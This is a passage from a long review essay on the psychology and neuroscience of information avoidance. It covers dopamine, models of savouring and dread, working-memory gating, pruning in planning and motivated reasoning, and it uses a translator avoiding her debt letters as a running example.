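In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani and colleagues (2020) gave 116 people L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, and another 116 a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Participants then invested 5 pounds in two of five imaginary companies and watched the whole market rise or fall. Their own shares moved in the same direction as the market 65% of the time. On each of 200 trials, they could bid up to 99 pence either to see what their shares were worth or to avoid seeing it. Higher bids made them more likely to get the outcome they had bid for. They could not use the information to change their investments.

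| Average per person | Placebo | L-DOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a payment to know | 71 | 73 |
| Trials with a payment not to know | 28 | 28 |
| Trials with no payment | 94 | 93 |
| Size of payments to know | 18p | 16p |
| Size of payments not to know | 11p | 10p |
| Extra value of knowing when the market rose rather than fell | 1.9p | 0.4p (may be chance) |

The L-DOPA group did not pay to know more often, so dopamine does not seem to simply make people more curious. Only the last row shows an effect of the drug. A fuller analysis that accounted for how far the market had moved also found that whether prospects were good or bad made less difference to the L-DOPA group, although the result was close to what chance could produce.

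L-DOPA changed how people bid when they expected losses. In the placebo group, people bid more to see their shares when they expected larger gains, but hardly more when they expected larger losses. In the L-DOPA group, bids rose with the size of both. The drug did not change how people thought their shares had done, or their reported mood or alertness.

To explain this, Vellani and colleagues suggest that when the market falls, people expect both to lose money and to feel bad when they see the loss. L-DOPA may interfere with the dips in dopamine that signal the expected bad feeling, so that people expect bad news to hurt less. If so, the drug would leave the translator just as sure that she owes money but less afraid to read about it. The researchers could not test this explanation because they did not ask participants how they expected to feel. They also predict that patients taking L-DOPA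 may expose themselves to more bad news. But both groups paid to avoid information equally often, so there is little reason to think that the drug would lead people to open many letters they would otherwise leave sealed.

### Savouring and dread

In *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016), Iigaya, Story and colleagues argue that information need not have value of its own. People enjoy looking forward to good things, which economists call savouring, and dread bad ones. Iigaya and colleagues propose that surprising news makes both feelings stronger.

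In their model, a person learns at time 0 that a reward R will arrive at time T. Her anticipation at time t is

a(t) = R · e^(−ν(T − t)),

where ν sets how steeply it rises as the reward approaches. The value of the news is

Q = η · V[anticipation] + V[reward],

where V is the discounted value of each part, with the anticipation added up over the whole wait. The weight η depends on surprise:

η = η₀ + c · |δ|.

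Here δ is the reward prediction error that the news causes, η₀ is the weight when there is no surprise, and c sets how much surprise adds to that weight.

Suppose the translator has a 50% chance of a prize worth 1, η₀ and c both equal 1, and time has no effect. If nobody tells her the result, she savours half a prize, worth 0.5. If she hears that she has won, the news is 0.5 better than she expected, so she savours the prize at 1.5 times its value. If she hears that she has lost, she savours nothing. Hearing the result is therefore worth 0.75 on average, so she prefers to know. But if she dreads losing as much as she savours winning, surprise strengthens both feelings equally and the advantage of knowing disappears.

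The length of the wait therefore matters, because a longer wait gives more time for savouring even though the number of bits in the news stays the same. Iigaya and colleagues tested this with 14 heterosexual men, using erotic pictures as rewards because participants could enjoy them at once, unlike money. With waits of 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, the men did not care whether they knew in advance if a picture was coming, but with waits of 20 or 40 seconds, they preferred to know. The researchers found the same pattern in another 31 men, with the waits in random order.

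In the fitted model, savouring builds up slowly over the wait, while dread is concentrated near the end. At the fitted rates and without surprise, a 20-second wait brings 2.8 times as much savouring as a 2.5-second wait but about a fifth less dread, because the dread comes later and so counts for less.

The model also explains some odd behaviour in pigeons. If the wait for food is long enough, some pigeons choose a 50% chance of food over certain food, provided they get an early signal of whether it is coming. When a signal shows that food is coming, some peck excitedly if the food was uncertain until then, but are much calmer if it was certain all along.

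Iigaya and colleagues also reinterpret a later monkey study, in which Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from the lateral habenula, a small region whose neurons respond in the opposite way to dopamine neurons. The habenula neurons responded differently to the same informative shape depending on how likely such a shape had been, and Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka took this as an information prediction error. Iigaya and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward prediction error would produce the same pattern if the brain counted anticipation as part of the reward. *The value of what's to come*, a later imaging study, found midbrain activity that followed this combined error for reward and anticipation. Brydevall and colleagues accept that their results fit either explanation.

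The experiments on waiting have another possible explanation. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on animals, discusses the view that long periods of uncertainty are unpleasant. Someone who dislikes suspense would also care more about early news when the wait is long. But if the wait is very long, that person should still want the news, whereas in Iigaya and colleagues' model people discount a distant reward so heavily that they should eventually stop caring about it. Iigaya and colleagues calculated that they would need waits of more than 135 seconds to detect this decline, and they did not test any that long.

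A price that investors already know no longer surprises them, so the model also cannot easily explain why some prefer to look at it again.

### Pain for the result of a coin flip

Some people will endure pain to get information, even when there is little time for savouring. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered 40 people a series of coin flips, each of which won them one of two sums. Participants saw both sums but not which side of the coin paid which. To find out, they had to accept a few seconds of painful heat on the forearm. If they refused, they still kept the winnings but never learned how much that flip had won.

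The researchers adjusted the heat to each person. The strongest pain, which participants rated about 15 out of 20, came at 46°C on average. People were less willing to accept stronger pain, but they still accepted the strongest in nearly half of the trials. Refusing did not save any time. People accepted pain more often when the two sums were further apart, which fits a desire to reduce uncertainty about something that mattered. They also accepted it more often when the sums were larger on average, which fits a preference for good news.

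An account of information avoidance has to allow for this much curiosity about a useless fact. But participants won money on every flip, so the experiment does not show whether people would accept pain to learn that they had lost money. Participants also saw each result within seconds of learning how much each side paid, so they had little time to savour it. They may still have enjoyed thinking about their winnings until the end of the session. People who volunteer for a pain study may also be unusually willing to accept pain.

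Bode and colleagues take their results to suggest that the brain compares pain and information through a shared mechanism. Participants' choices alone cannot establish this, because the brain may work out the values of pain and information in different places before comparing them.

### Separate signals, combined later

*Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020) reviews evidence that the brain partly separates information from other rewards. In monkeys, some neurons in the cingulate cortex and basal ganglia become more active as the animal gets closer to finding out what an uncertain reward will be. They respond much less if the reward is certain or no information is coming. These neurons are strongly active before the monkey shifts its gaze towards an informative signal, but their activity has no comparable relation to its pursuit of water. When researchers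 switched off parts of the basal ganglia that contain such neurons, the monkeys became worse at looking towards information.

When an animal chooses between more juice and earlier news, its brain must still combine the two values. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations* (2024) reports that neurons in the lateral habenula do this, and that the habenula influences the choice. The learning hypothesis could be true even if separate circuits value information and money, as long as the brain combines the two values before a person acts, so that expected distress can outweigh the usefulness of a fact.

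For reward to explain information avoidance, bad news must count against looking, and animals differ in whether it does. According to Ajuwon and colleagues, pigeons and starlings will choose an option that reveals the outcome early even when it gives one-fifth of the reward of the alternative. Yet pigeons seem uninterested in signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes. Rats prefer the informative option even when no distinct signal indicates good news, so they may partly want to escape uncertainty. Goldfish showed no preference for advance information. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov report that people vary too, with some guided by how uncertain they are, some by how good the news is likely to be, and some by both.

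### What these studies can show about learning

Brain scans, like the surveys of investors, cannot show whether people dislike looking because of past experience or because they have just imagined the news.

The monkey experiments are better evidence of learning. Nobody could explain the colours to the monkeys, so they had to learn from experience which one brought information, and they relearned this when the meanings changed. The prospect of information, or whatever pleasure came with it, was enough to train an eye movement. But the monkeys were learning to seek information about water, and no experiment showed one learning to look away from bad news or drop a thought.

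Dopamine signals seem to depend on what an animal believes. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on a recent experiment, describes dopamine responses that tracked prediction errors calculated from the animals' belief states. A demand for payment could therefore cause a dip in dopamine as soon as the translator reads it.

This alone would not teach her to avoid letters. If her feelings are proportional to how much better or worse each letter is than she expected, the dips after demands and the bursts after clean letters cancel out on average. To learn to avoid letters, she must feel the disappointment more strongly than the relief, or dread the payment after a demand more than she enjoys the calm after a clean letter.

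The drug study did not test learning. On each trial, participants could judge what to expect from the market's movement, and earlier results had no bearing on the next one. Vellani and colleagues also checked whether earlier results changed how much people would pay to know, and found no sign that they did. If people quickly learned from disappointing results not to look, some effect might have appeared over 200 trials. But the sums were small, and an hour with imaginary shares may not have been enough to change habits people had formed over years of dealing with real bills.

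L-DOPA could have changed how the participants felt about the choice without changing what they learned from it. Dopamine may also affect which thoughts stay in working memory, and a single dose cannot separate these effects. A better test would give people the drug or a placebo while they receive bad news, wait until the drug has worn off, and then see which group is more willing to look at such news again.

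## Models in which reward trains what is held in mind

Working memory is what a person has in mind at the moment, such as a phone number she is about to dial. It holds only a few items, so something must control what enters it and what gets replaced. Theories of the mind often left this job to an unexplained "executive", in effect a little person inside the head. In *Making working memory work* (2006), Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank tried to explain this control without an executive. Their computer model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia, PBWM, replaces it with many simple choices trained by reward.

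### A gate trained by dopamine

Gating is the choice of what enters working memory, what stays and what leaves. The model treats working memory as a set of slots in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Each slot has a gate. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, can open each gate or keep it shut.

LibreTexts' *The PBWM Computational Model*, a textbook chapter by O'Reilly, Frank and others, describes how a slot stores information. Suppose the translator reads that she owes 2,400 pounds. While she looks at the figure, the outer layers of a slot represent it. Go cells in the basal ganglia promote storing it, and NoGo cells inhibit this. If the Go cells are sufficiently more active, the gate opens, and the deeper layers of the slot keep the figure active after she puts the letter down. Otherwise the gate stays shut, the slot keeps whatever it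 held before, and the figure fades once she looks away.

A second set of gates controls whether an item stored in working memory affects what she does next. Her debt could therefore fail to influence her in two ways. The figure might never enter her working memory, or she might hold it there and still book a holiday as if she owed nothing.

At first, the gates open by trial and error. Each opening leaves a chemical tag on the connections that caused it. When a reward or a disappointment follows, dopamine changes the connections that still carry a tag. In simplified form, the rule is

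δ = r − r_expected

G ← G + α · e · δ

N ← N − α · e · δ

G and N are the strengths of the Go and NoGo connections for one gating choice, δ is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate. The tag e is 1 if the gate opened recently and 0 otherwise.

Suppose G is 0.6 and N is 0.4 when the translator reads the figure, so the gate opens and she keeps the debt in mind. Her evening is 4 points worse than she expected. With a learning rate of 0.05, G falls to 0.4 and N rises to 0.6, so the gate will stay shut for the next figure of this kind. If the evening had been 4 points better than expected, perhaps because she used the figure to work out a payment plan, G would have risen to 0.8. In this simplified version, a gate that stays shut leaves no tag, so she learns nothing about what she would have gained by opening it.

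According to LibreTexts, such tags can last for up to 90 minutes. A ruined evening can therefore affect the choice that led to it, but a surcharge in the spring comes too late to do so. The chapter also describes how a sign of progress towards a goal can train the steps before it, which partly solves this problem. If the translator felt relieved as soon as she arranged to pay in instalments, that relief could strengthen the habit of keeping such figures in mind.

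Tags can also cause the wrong choice to be reinforced. If another gate regularly happens to open just before a success, the reward strengthens the choice to open it too. The chapter suggests that human superstition may arise in a similar way.

PBWM closely fits the idea of thinking as action. *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating* explains that the model uses the same basic operations, trained by the same dopamine signals, to release movements and to admit items to memory. In *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing*, Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2013) extended it to short sequences of steps with a reward only at the end. Their simulated agent goes left or right through a series of rooms and has to remember its choices so that any reward in the last rooms can strengthen the whole sequence. The evidence that real brains update working memory in this way is less developed.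 *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* says several earlier studies give "initial support" for a role of the basal ganglia.

### Networks that stop storing things

Soni and Frank (2025) found in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* that PBWM networks can learn to leave their memory empty. This is unexpected because the networks usually earn reward for remembering correctly, and no item is more unpleasant than another, so they should learn to keep whatever is useful.

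Soni and Frank showed their networks coloured bars, one at a time, each tilted at a different angle. The network then saw one angle without its colour and had to report the colour, earning more reward for closer answers. The networks had two memory slots and trained for 50,000 trials, with up to two, three or four bars to remember at once. With two bars, they learned to fill both slots every time. With more bars than slots, they used the slots less and sometimes left one empty.

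With four bars and two slots, even a network that stored two colours perfectly would have to guess half the time. Each bad guess causes a dip in dopamine, which weakens the gate openings that came before it, including those that stored a correct colour. After enough dips, the gates stay shut. Soni and Frank compare this to giving up. Networks that could merge similar colours into one slot did better, because they used that slot more often and had more chances to earn a reward with it.

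Extra slots did not solve the problem. Networks with eight slots had more than enough room for four colours, but when they had to report one, they read out an average of 2.5 slots at once. A nearly correct answer earned some reward, which strengthened every gate that had opened beforehand, whether or not that gate had helped. This failure of credit assignment happened in a task that lasted only a few steps.

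Performance also depended on the relative effects of dopamine bursts, which signal good surprises, and dips, which signal bad ones. With three or four bars, networks did best when bursts had somewhat more effect than dips. When dips had a much larger effect, even the networks that could merge colours failed to use both slots well.

These results suggest that people may stop thinking about something because the thought hasn't helped them, whether or not it is painful. If the translator has no money and every attempt to plan around the debt fails, she may stop keeping the figure in mind for this reason. She would behave like someone who avoids the figure because it is painful. But if she stopped because the thought didn't help, she should start thinking about the debt again once a method of paying begins to work, even if the thought is as unpleasant as before.

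### Trains of thought that break off

In *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, Dayan and Huys (2008) built a model in which feelings do matter. It covers whole trains of thought rather than single items. Each thought is an action that moves the thinker from one belief state to another, and the train ends when it reaches an outcome that feels good or bad.

The model has 800 internal states, which are neutral in themselves, and 200 outcomes. Half of each are on the good side and half on the bad side. An internal state on the bad side has eight links: three to other bad internal states, three to bad outcomes, and one each to a good internal state and a good outcome. The pattern is reversed on the good side. The outcomes have random values, with as much good as bad overall. A typical bad outcome is worth about −0.8.

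The value V(s) of an internal state s is an estimate of how the train will end. Every value starts at zero, and the thinker updates it after each step to a new state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + ε · [γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate ε is 0.05. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so later outcomes count for less. For an outcome, V is how good or bad it feels.

So far, bad and good thoughts are treated alike. Dayan and Huys then add a rule for breaking off:

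chance of continuing = 1 if V(s) is zero or more

chance of continuing = e^(k · V(s)) if V(s) is below zero

In the main simulation k is 20, which makes the rule very strict. A train has a 37% chance of continuing at a state with a value of −0.05, a 14% chance at −0.1, and a 2% chance at −0.2. When a train breaks off, a new one starts from a random internal state.

After 20,000 trains of thought without this rule, the estimates were close to the true values, and bad outcomes came up as often as good ones. With the rule, the thinker reached bad outcomes less often, and the worst ones least often. Its estimates for bad states stayed much too close to zero. It had better outcomes on average and spent 55% of the time in the good internal states instead of 50%.

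Such a strict rule gains only five percentage points because each new train of thought has an even chance of starting on the bad side, so the thinker keeps landing there however quickly she leaves. Given the links in the model, even someone who broke off at once in every bad state would spend only about 57% of her time on the good side. Dropping bad thoughts improves a person's state of mind much less if she can't control which thought comes next.

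### The same loop with three thoughts

Suppose that, in the translator's mind, "the letter" always leads to "the debt", which always leads to "I can't pay", an unpleasant thought with a reward of −1. If later outcomes are not discounted, both earlier thoughts have a true value of −1. Her estimates for both start at 0 because she has never followed this chain before.

The first time, she goes from the letter to the debt and then to the outcome without stopping, and her estimate for "the debt" falls to −0.05. Her estimate for "the letter" does not change yet, because "the debt" still had a value of 0 when she moved to it.

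The next time she arrives at "the debt", she has only a 37% chance of continuing. Otherwise her mind jumps to something else, and she learns nothing about how the chain ends. On average, she has to arrive at the thought 2.7 times to follow it to the end again. When she does, the estimate falls a little further, and she becomes even less likely to reach the outcome on later visits.

| Times she has reached "I can't pay" | Estimate for "the debt" | Chance of continuing | Arrivals before she next reaches it, on average |
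|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 14% | 7 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 6% | 17 |
| 4 | −0.19 | 2% | 41 |
| 5 | −0.23 | 1% | 92 |

The translator needs about 69 arrivals at "the debt" to reach the outcome five times, and her estimate is then −0.23. Someone who never broke off would have reached the outcome all 69 times and have an estimate of −0.97, which is nearly correct. The translator avoids the thought almost completely even though she greatly underestimates how bad it is.

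Meanwhile, the estimate for "the letter" slowly follows the one for "the debt" downward. Once it has fallen to −0.1, she goes from thinking about the letter to thinking about the debt only 14% of the time. The avoidance has spread back to an earlier, more harmless thought, much as credit assignment made her dread the envelope before she opened it.

She is also slow to notice good news. If a client pays an old invoice, "the debt" now leads to "I can pay it", worth +1, but she will reach "the debt" another 92 times on average before she finds out. One pleasant ending raises her estimate only to −0.16, and she still continues less than 4% of the time. This slow recovery is expected if avoidance depends on experience.

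The translator underestimates how bad things are. The model explains how she might know that she has a debt, give it little weight in her plans and rarely think far enough ahead to correct this. It does not explain how she might come to believe that there is no debt, because it does not represent the probability that she owes money.

### When the brake fails

Dayan and Huys devised the model to explain a puzzle about serotonin, another chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. Drugs thought to raise serotonin treat depression, and a diet that lowers it can bring back symptoms in some people who have recovered. Yet serotonin seems to be involved in predicting bad events, so one might expect people with less of it to feel better.

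They propose that serotonin cuts off trains of thought that are heading toward bad outcomes. They let the simulated thinker learn with this inhibition in place, then removed it by setting k to 0. The average outcome became slightly negative. Many outcomes were also worse than the thinker expected, because its trains of thought now reached bad outcomes that its estimates had rated as mild. In the example, the translator would expect −0.23 and get −1.

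If new trains of thought also tended to start from the worst states, the share of time spent on the good side fell to 27%. This resembles the worry and rumination that the learning hypothesis has trouble explaining. But Dayan and Huys built this tendency into the model rather than having the thinker learn it from reward.

In another version, the thinker could prefer thoughts that led to better states. When this preference was strong enough, breaking off a train of thought did more harm than good, because every bad state had a link to a good one and stopping meant losing the chance to follow it. Someone who can steer her thoughts may therefore do best to keep thinking about her debt until she gets to a payment plan.

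### Planning beyond a large loss

The model predicts that people will stop thinking through a sequence of choices when they come to something bad. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested this with a planning game. They call the behaviour pruning.

The 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen. In each box they could press one of two keys, which led to different boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed amount of money. Most moves won 20 or 140 pence or lost 20 pence. Three moves led to a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. Participants first learned the map until they could reach a target box in nine attempts out of ten. They then had to plan sequences of two to eight moves that would earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 256 possible sequences, too many for anyone to check.

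Pruning at large losses cost nothing in the group that could lose 140 pence, because there was always an equally good sequence without a large loss. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through a large loss to reach a gain of 140 pence, so pruning cost these participants money, and it cost the most in the group whose large loss was smallest.

Huys and colleagues compared several models of the participants' choices. In the pruning model, the value of a move is

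payoff of the move + (1 − c) × value of the best continuation,

where c is the chance that the planner stops thinking at that point. This chance can be higher after a large loss than after other moves. Suppose a move loses 70 and the next gains 140, for a total gain of 70. A planner who stops 60% of the time after a large loss values the pair at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and would rather have a sequence that merely breaks even.

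For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. The chance of stopping after a large loss did not differ detectably between the groups, so people pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it was harmless. A model in which people thought every sequence through to the end predicted 77% of choices, and the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91%.

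The data favoured a model with pruning even after the researchers allowed for people disliking losses more than they like gains, which could have produced the results by itself. Participants weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain.

Participants could sometimes plan beyond a loss. With three moves left, those in the 70-pence group often accepted the loss at once to get the larger gain, but they tended to miss the same opportunity when it came two moves into a sequence of five. This suggests that pruning matters most when planning is already difficult.

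The best model also needed a second influence, which was clearly learned. One move lost 20 pence but often led to a gain of 140 on the following move. When participants had only one move left, they could not get that gain, and the alternative move would have earned them 20. They still chose the losing move about 40% of the time, because past rewards had made it attractive.

Pruning a line of thought can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether the bad news comes after the point where they stop or before it. In Dayan and Huys's simulation, thinking stops before the bad outcome, so the thinker ends up too optimistic. In this game, people have already counted the loss when they stop, and they miss the gain that follows, so they end up too pessimistic. If the translator stopped at "I owe 2,400 pounds", she would never get to the instalments, and her situation would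 seem worse than it is.

### Pruning in people with depression

If serotonin controls pruning and depression involves too little serotonin, depressed people should prune less. But in the 2012 experiment, healthy people with slightly more depressive symptoms pruned more. Huys and colleagues suggested that heavy pruning might make people vulnerable to depression, and that pruning would fail once they became depressed.

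Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, compared 30 people who had depression and were not taking antidepressants with 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned at large losses, and they did not differ in how much. The data were nearly four times as likely if the groups pruned equally as if they differed. Among the depressed participants, symptom severity was unrelated to pruning. The earlier link between pruning and mild symptoms had also not appeared in a follow-up study.

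Most of the depressed participants had mild or moderate symptoms, and nobody measured their serotonin, so the theory might still apply to severe cases. For now, the evidence supports pruning but not the proposed link with depression.

The replication also makes loss aversion a less likely explanation for pruning. In the best-fitting model, participants were about three times as sensitive to the large gain as to the large loss, yet they still tended to prune at the loss. But everyone in this study played the version with a loss of 140 pence, in which pruning doesn't reduce earnings. The study confirmed that people prune, but did not test again whether they do so when it reduces their earnings.

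The learned attraction to previously rewarded moves was also less robust than pruning. Adding it to the model did not improve the fit to the 2022 data enough to justify the extra complexity.

### A reflex, a habit or a way to save effort

The translator might drop the thought of her debt by reflex. In that case, she has learned from experience that the thought leads to something bad, but she didn't have to learn to stop thinking it. Similarly, in Dayan and Huys's model, estimates of where a thought leads change with experience, while the rule for breaking it off stays fixed.

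If she has instead learned a habit of stopping, then stopping is an action with a learned value. She stops because stopping has brought relief before, and she would do it less if it began to bring worse results. The learning hypothesis requires this version if reward is to train the dropping of a thought in the same way as a movement. The gate in PBWM also works this way, since reward directly changes the tendency to open it.

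Huys and colleagues argue that pruning is a reflex because people kept doing it even when it lost them money. They compare it to the behaviour of pigeons, which keep pecking at a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the food. An experiment by Cools and colleagues, described by Dayan and Huys, also suggests a reflex. Participants had to press one button for each of two pictures. One button always brought a symbolic reward and the other a symbolic punishment, whether or not it was the right one to press. Participants more often failed to press the punished button when they should have, although this did not spare them the punishment. The difference disappeared when the researchers lowered participants' serotonin. Holding back brought no benefit in this task, so people could hardly have learned to do it from the outcomes they received there.

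The planning game is weaker evidence against a habit. A participant who stops thinking ahead when she reaches a loss usually doesn't make that move, so she may never notice the gain she has missed. A habit of stopping at losses, brought from everyday life, could survive the experiment even though it was costing her money. To tell a habit from a reflex, researchers could show participants after every sequence what they had missed. A habit should weaken over time, while a reflex should persist until the loss no longer seemed bad.

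Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, argue that people prune to save time, which may make both of the previous explanations unnecessary. Their simulated planner thinks one step further along a sequence only if what it might find is likely enough to change its decision. A large loss makes a sequence look so much worse than the alternatives that thinking further along it would rarely change the decision.

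Suppose one sequence looks worth 20 pence and another looks worth 0, but thinking further about the second is equally likely to raise or lower that estimate by 50. If the estimate rises to 50, the planner switches and gains 30, so thinking further is worth 15 pence on average. If the second sequence instead begins with a large loss and looks worth −100, thinking further could raise the estimate only to −50. That wouldn't change the decision, so thinking further is worth nothing, and even a planner with no emotional response to losses would stop there.

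This planner reproduced the main results of the game. It chose the best sequence less often when that sequence contained a large loss, when the loss was larger, and when there were more moves to plan. But it did better than people on the shortest sequences. People in one group often failed to choose the best sequence when it contained a large loss, even with only four sequences to consider. A lack of time or memory seems unlikely to explain this. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may stop planning early whenever more thought does not seem worthwhile.

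On this account, pruning is a sensible use of limited time, and a loss matters only because it makes a sequence less likely to be the best. The account would not explain why someone avoids an unpleasant fact that could change her decision. To test whether pruning is instead a reflex, researchers could keep the usefulness of further thought the same and vary only how unpleasant the next step is, for example by attaching a mild electric shock to the picture that stands for it. A planner who is only saving time should think just as far with the shock as without it.

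All three explanations fit much of the evidence, but the reflex explanation has the most direct support. None of these studies rewarded people for breaking off a thought and then checked whether they did it more often.

### Learning which mental step to take

People can learn a habit of dropping thoughts only if reward can train mental actions. In *The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior*, Hitchcock and Frank (2024) directly compared learning mental actions with learning movements. They recruited 300 people online for two experiments and analysed data from 263, after excluding those who performed at chance or repeated one response too often.

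In the first experiment, participants saw an abstract picture and two numbers, such as 18 and 3. They could add the numbers and type 21, or subtract them and type 15. Both answers were valid, but for each picture one operation paid better. For some pictures, the better operation won money 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. For others, the chances were 40% and 10%. Half of the pictures involved avoiding losses instead of winning money. The numbers changed on every trial, so participants had to learn which operation to use for each picture rather than which keys to press.

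In the comparison task, participants saw pairs of letters and learned whether to type the pair at the top or the bottom of the screen. This task had the same number of key presses and the same chances of reward, but required no calculation. The second experiment tested whether arithmetic was the problem. For the mental actions, participants now put letters in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order, and for the movements, they typed numbers from one diagonal of the screen or the other.

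After 160 trials of each kind with feedback, participants took a test without feedback. In both experiments, they learned the mental actions less well than the movements, and they still did worse on them in the test. The more difficult practice did not help them remember what they had learned, although difficult practice sometimes does. However, 33 to 39% of participants, depending on the experiment and the phase, did better with the mental actions.

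Hitchcock and Frank explained the results with a model in which people learn the value of each action from reward. When they don't use an action on a trial, its value fades towards a starting point. In the second experiment, values typically faded by 20% per trial for mental actions and by 16% for movements. At those rates, after ten trials without use, a person would retain about 11% of what they had learned about a mental action and 17% of what they had learned about a movement. In the first experiment, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The model also gave only rough estimates of the rate of fading.

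They suggest that the difficulty lies in credit assignment. A person has to decide to subtract, work out the answer and type it before the reward arrives. The reward should strengthen the decision, but by then the calculation has used the same working memory she needs to keep track of what she decided.

### What this means for unpleasant thoughts

The experiment shows that people can learn from reward alone which mental operation to use, and can apply it to new numbers. This supports the part of the hypothesis that had the least direct evidence. Together with the earlier finding that people learn planning strategies from their results, it makes it reasonable to treat thinking as a kind of action.

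But if mental actions are harder to learn than movements, learned avoidance should also be weaker for mental actions. The translator should learn to leave envelopes shut more readily than she learns to stop thinking about her debt, and the habit of not thinking about it should fade sooner if she doesn't use it. Much of the best evidence of avoidance concerns outward acts, such as logging in to an account, though these are also easier for researchers to observe than thoughts.

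This prediction may not hold. Adding and subtracting require a person to keep information in mind and change it, and Hitchcock and Frank do not expect their results to apply to mental processes that don't require this, such as turning attention to something. Dropping a thought may be more like turning attention away than like subtracting, so it could be as easy to learn as a movement, or easier.

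The researchers also deliberately left emotional content out of the task, to keep the mental actions and the movements comparable. They found no link between how people learned the mental actions and how prone they said they were to repetitive negative thinking. The experiment therefore shows that money can train a choice between two neutral mental actions, but it does not show that relief can train a person to drop a painful thought.

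Such training would matter less if people dropped unpleasant thoughts by reflex. The translator would then have to learn only that thinking about her debts leads to something bad, and not also that dropping the thought brings relief, which is the harder credit assignment problem. Teaching her that facing her debts helps in the long run might then do little to keep her thinking about them, unless the thought itself also began to seem less bad.

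## Why reward affects inquiry more than perception

If the translator learns from bad evenings to leave letters shut, it is odd that she never learns to misread them. Her evening goes wrong when she recognises the figure of 2,400 pounds, so if she simply learned to do less of whatever came just before a bad evening, she should, after enough letters, start seeing smaller figures.

### Lions and letters

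Alexander illustrates this puzzle with lions in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone mauled in lion country should learn to make fewer plans to go there, just as a person with an injured foot learns to walk differently. But recognising a lion is also unpleasant. If reward trained the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes take in, the way it trains plans, the person would learn not to recognise lions and would be killed by the next one.

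Alexander concludes that reward can train only some of the brain's processes. Roughly, it trains behaviour, which improves as a result, but not the processes that work out what is there, which would get worse. Some actions fall in between because people take them to find something out, such as turning to look at a large yellowish blob at the edge of their vision. Alexander thinks most people would turn and look, yet doing so resembles opening a budgeting program, which people with tax worries put off.

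He acknowledges that his explanation for the difference is speculative. Taxes and politics are so new to the human brain that it may handle them with a mixture of circuits, some of which reward can train. Or the brain may have evolved to handle such subjects with trainable circuits because this kept people happy and conformist.

A person who learned from immediate feelings would stop recognising lions while she was still turning her head to look for them. Suppose 5% of yellowish blobs are lions, seeing a lion feels like −10, and her expectations are correct, so she feels −0.5 before she turns her head. If she then sees a lion, the prediction error is −9.5. If she sees a bush, it is +0.5. The average error is 0.05 × −9.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0, so experience gives her no reason to turn her head less often. But once the image of a lion has reached her eyes, she can feel relief only by misclassifying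 it. Classing the shape as a lion brings −10, and classing it as a bush brings 0, at least until the lion moves. Yet people leave some letters unopened and correctly read the ones they open, so immediate feelings evidently do not train recognition in the way they train actions.

### Choosing what to learn from

Byrnes instead draws the line between choosing evidence and learning from it. *Valence & Beliefs* gives examples of both. Nobody keeps opening an empty wallet and expecting to find it full of cash, because seeing it empty corrects the brain's model of the world. A man who wants to believe that socialists are violent likewise cannot just decide to believe it. But he can search for news about violent socialists, read the first 50 stories and avoid thinking about how he chose them. His brain updates its model from those stories as it would from any others, and he ends up with a strong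 and sincere belief.

This account can explain responses to both the lion and the tax letter without separate circuits. Reward influences which evidence reaches the eye, and prediction governs how the brain interprets it. This improves on Alexander's guesses because it implies that people can go wrong about any subject, new or old, if they can choose their evidence.

This account also explains how people can avoid something that has never hurt them. Byrnes argues that people learn over a lifetime that thinking through a good argument against their view may lead them to doubt it. Doubt may be unpleasant because friends would disapprove, or because so much else would need rethinking. People are good at planning ahead, so the argument becomes unattractive before they have read it. By the same reasoning, the translator might leave her first letter from a pension office unopened. This makes the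 account harder to test, since people's avoidance of a subject need not match their history of bad news about it.

### Looking for reasons why a plan will fail

Reward can also affect a search that happens entirely in the mind. Byrnes begins with someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. She keeps the end of the plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and looks for a beginning that would plausibly lead there. In his model, the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. The open coconut is attractive, so it makes every thought that includes it more attractive, and she keeps searching.

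Now suppose she has designed a widget and tries to think of ways it might fail. This time she has to keep in mind "and then the widget fails", which means embarrassment and a lot of extra work. Say that this part of the thought is worth −5 and her interest in the problem is worth +2. Each step of the search then comes to −3, even a harmless step such as wondering whether a hinge will rust. She may never start, or she may stop at the first excuse. A colleague whose job is to find faults in the design wants it to fail, so for him the same search might come to +7. Byrnes thinks this is why companies give the job to a "red team" of other people.

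The designer would think of too few objections to her plan, even if she judged each one correctly. She is like the translator who stops checking her bill as soon as she finds an apparent mistake, but the designer stops because searching is unpleasant, while the translator stops because she has found what she wanted.

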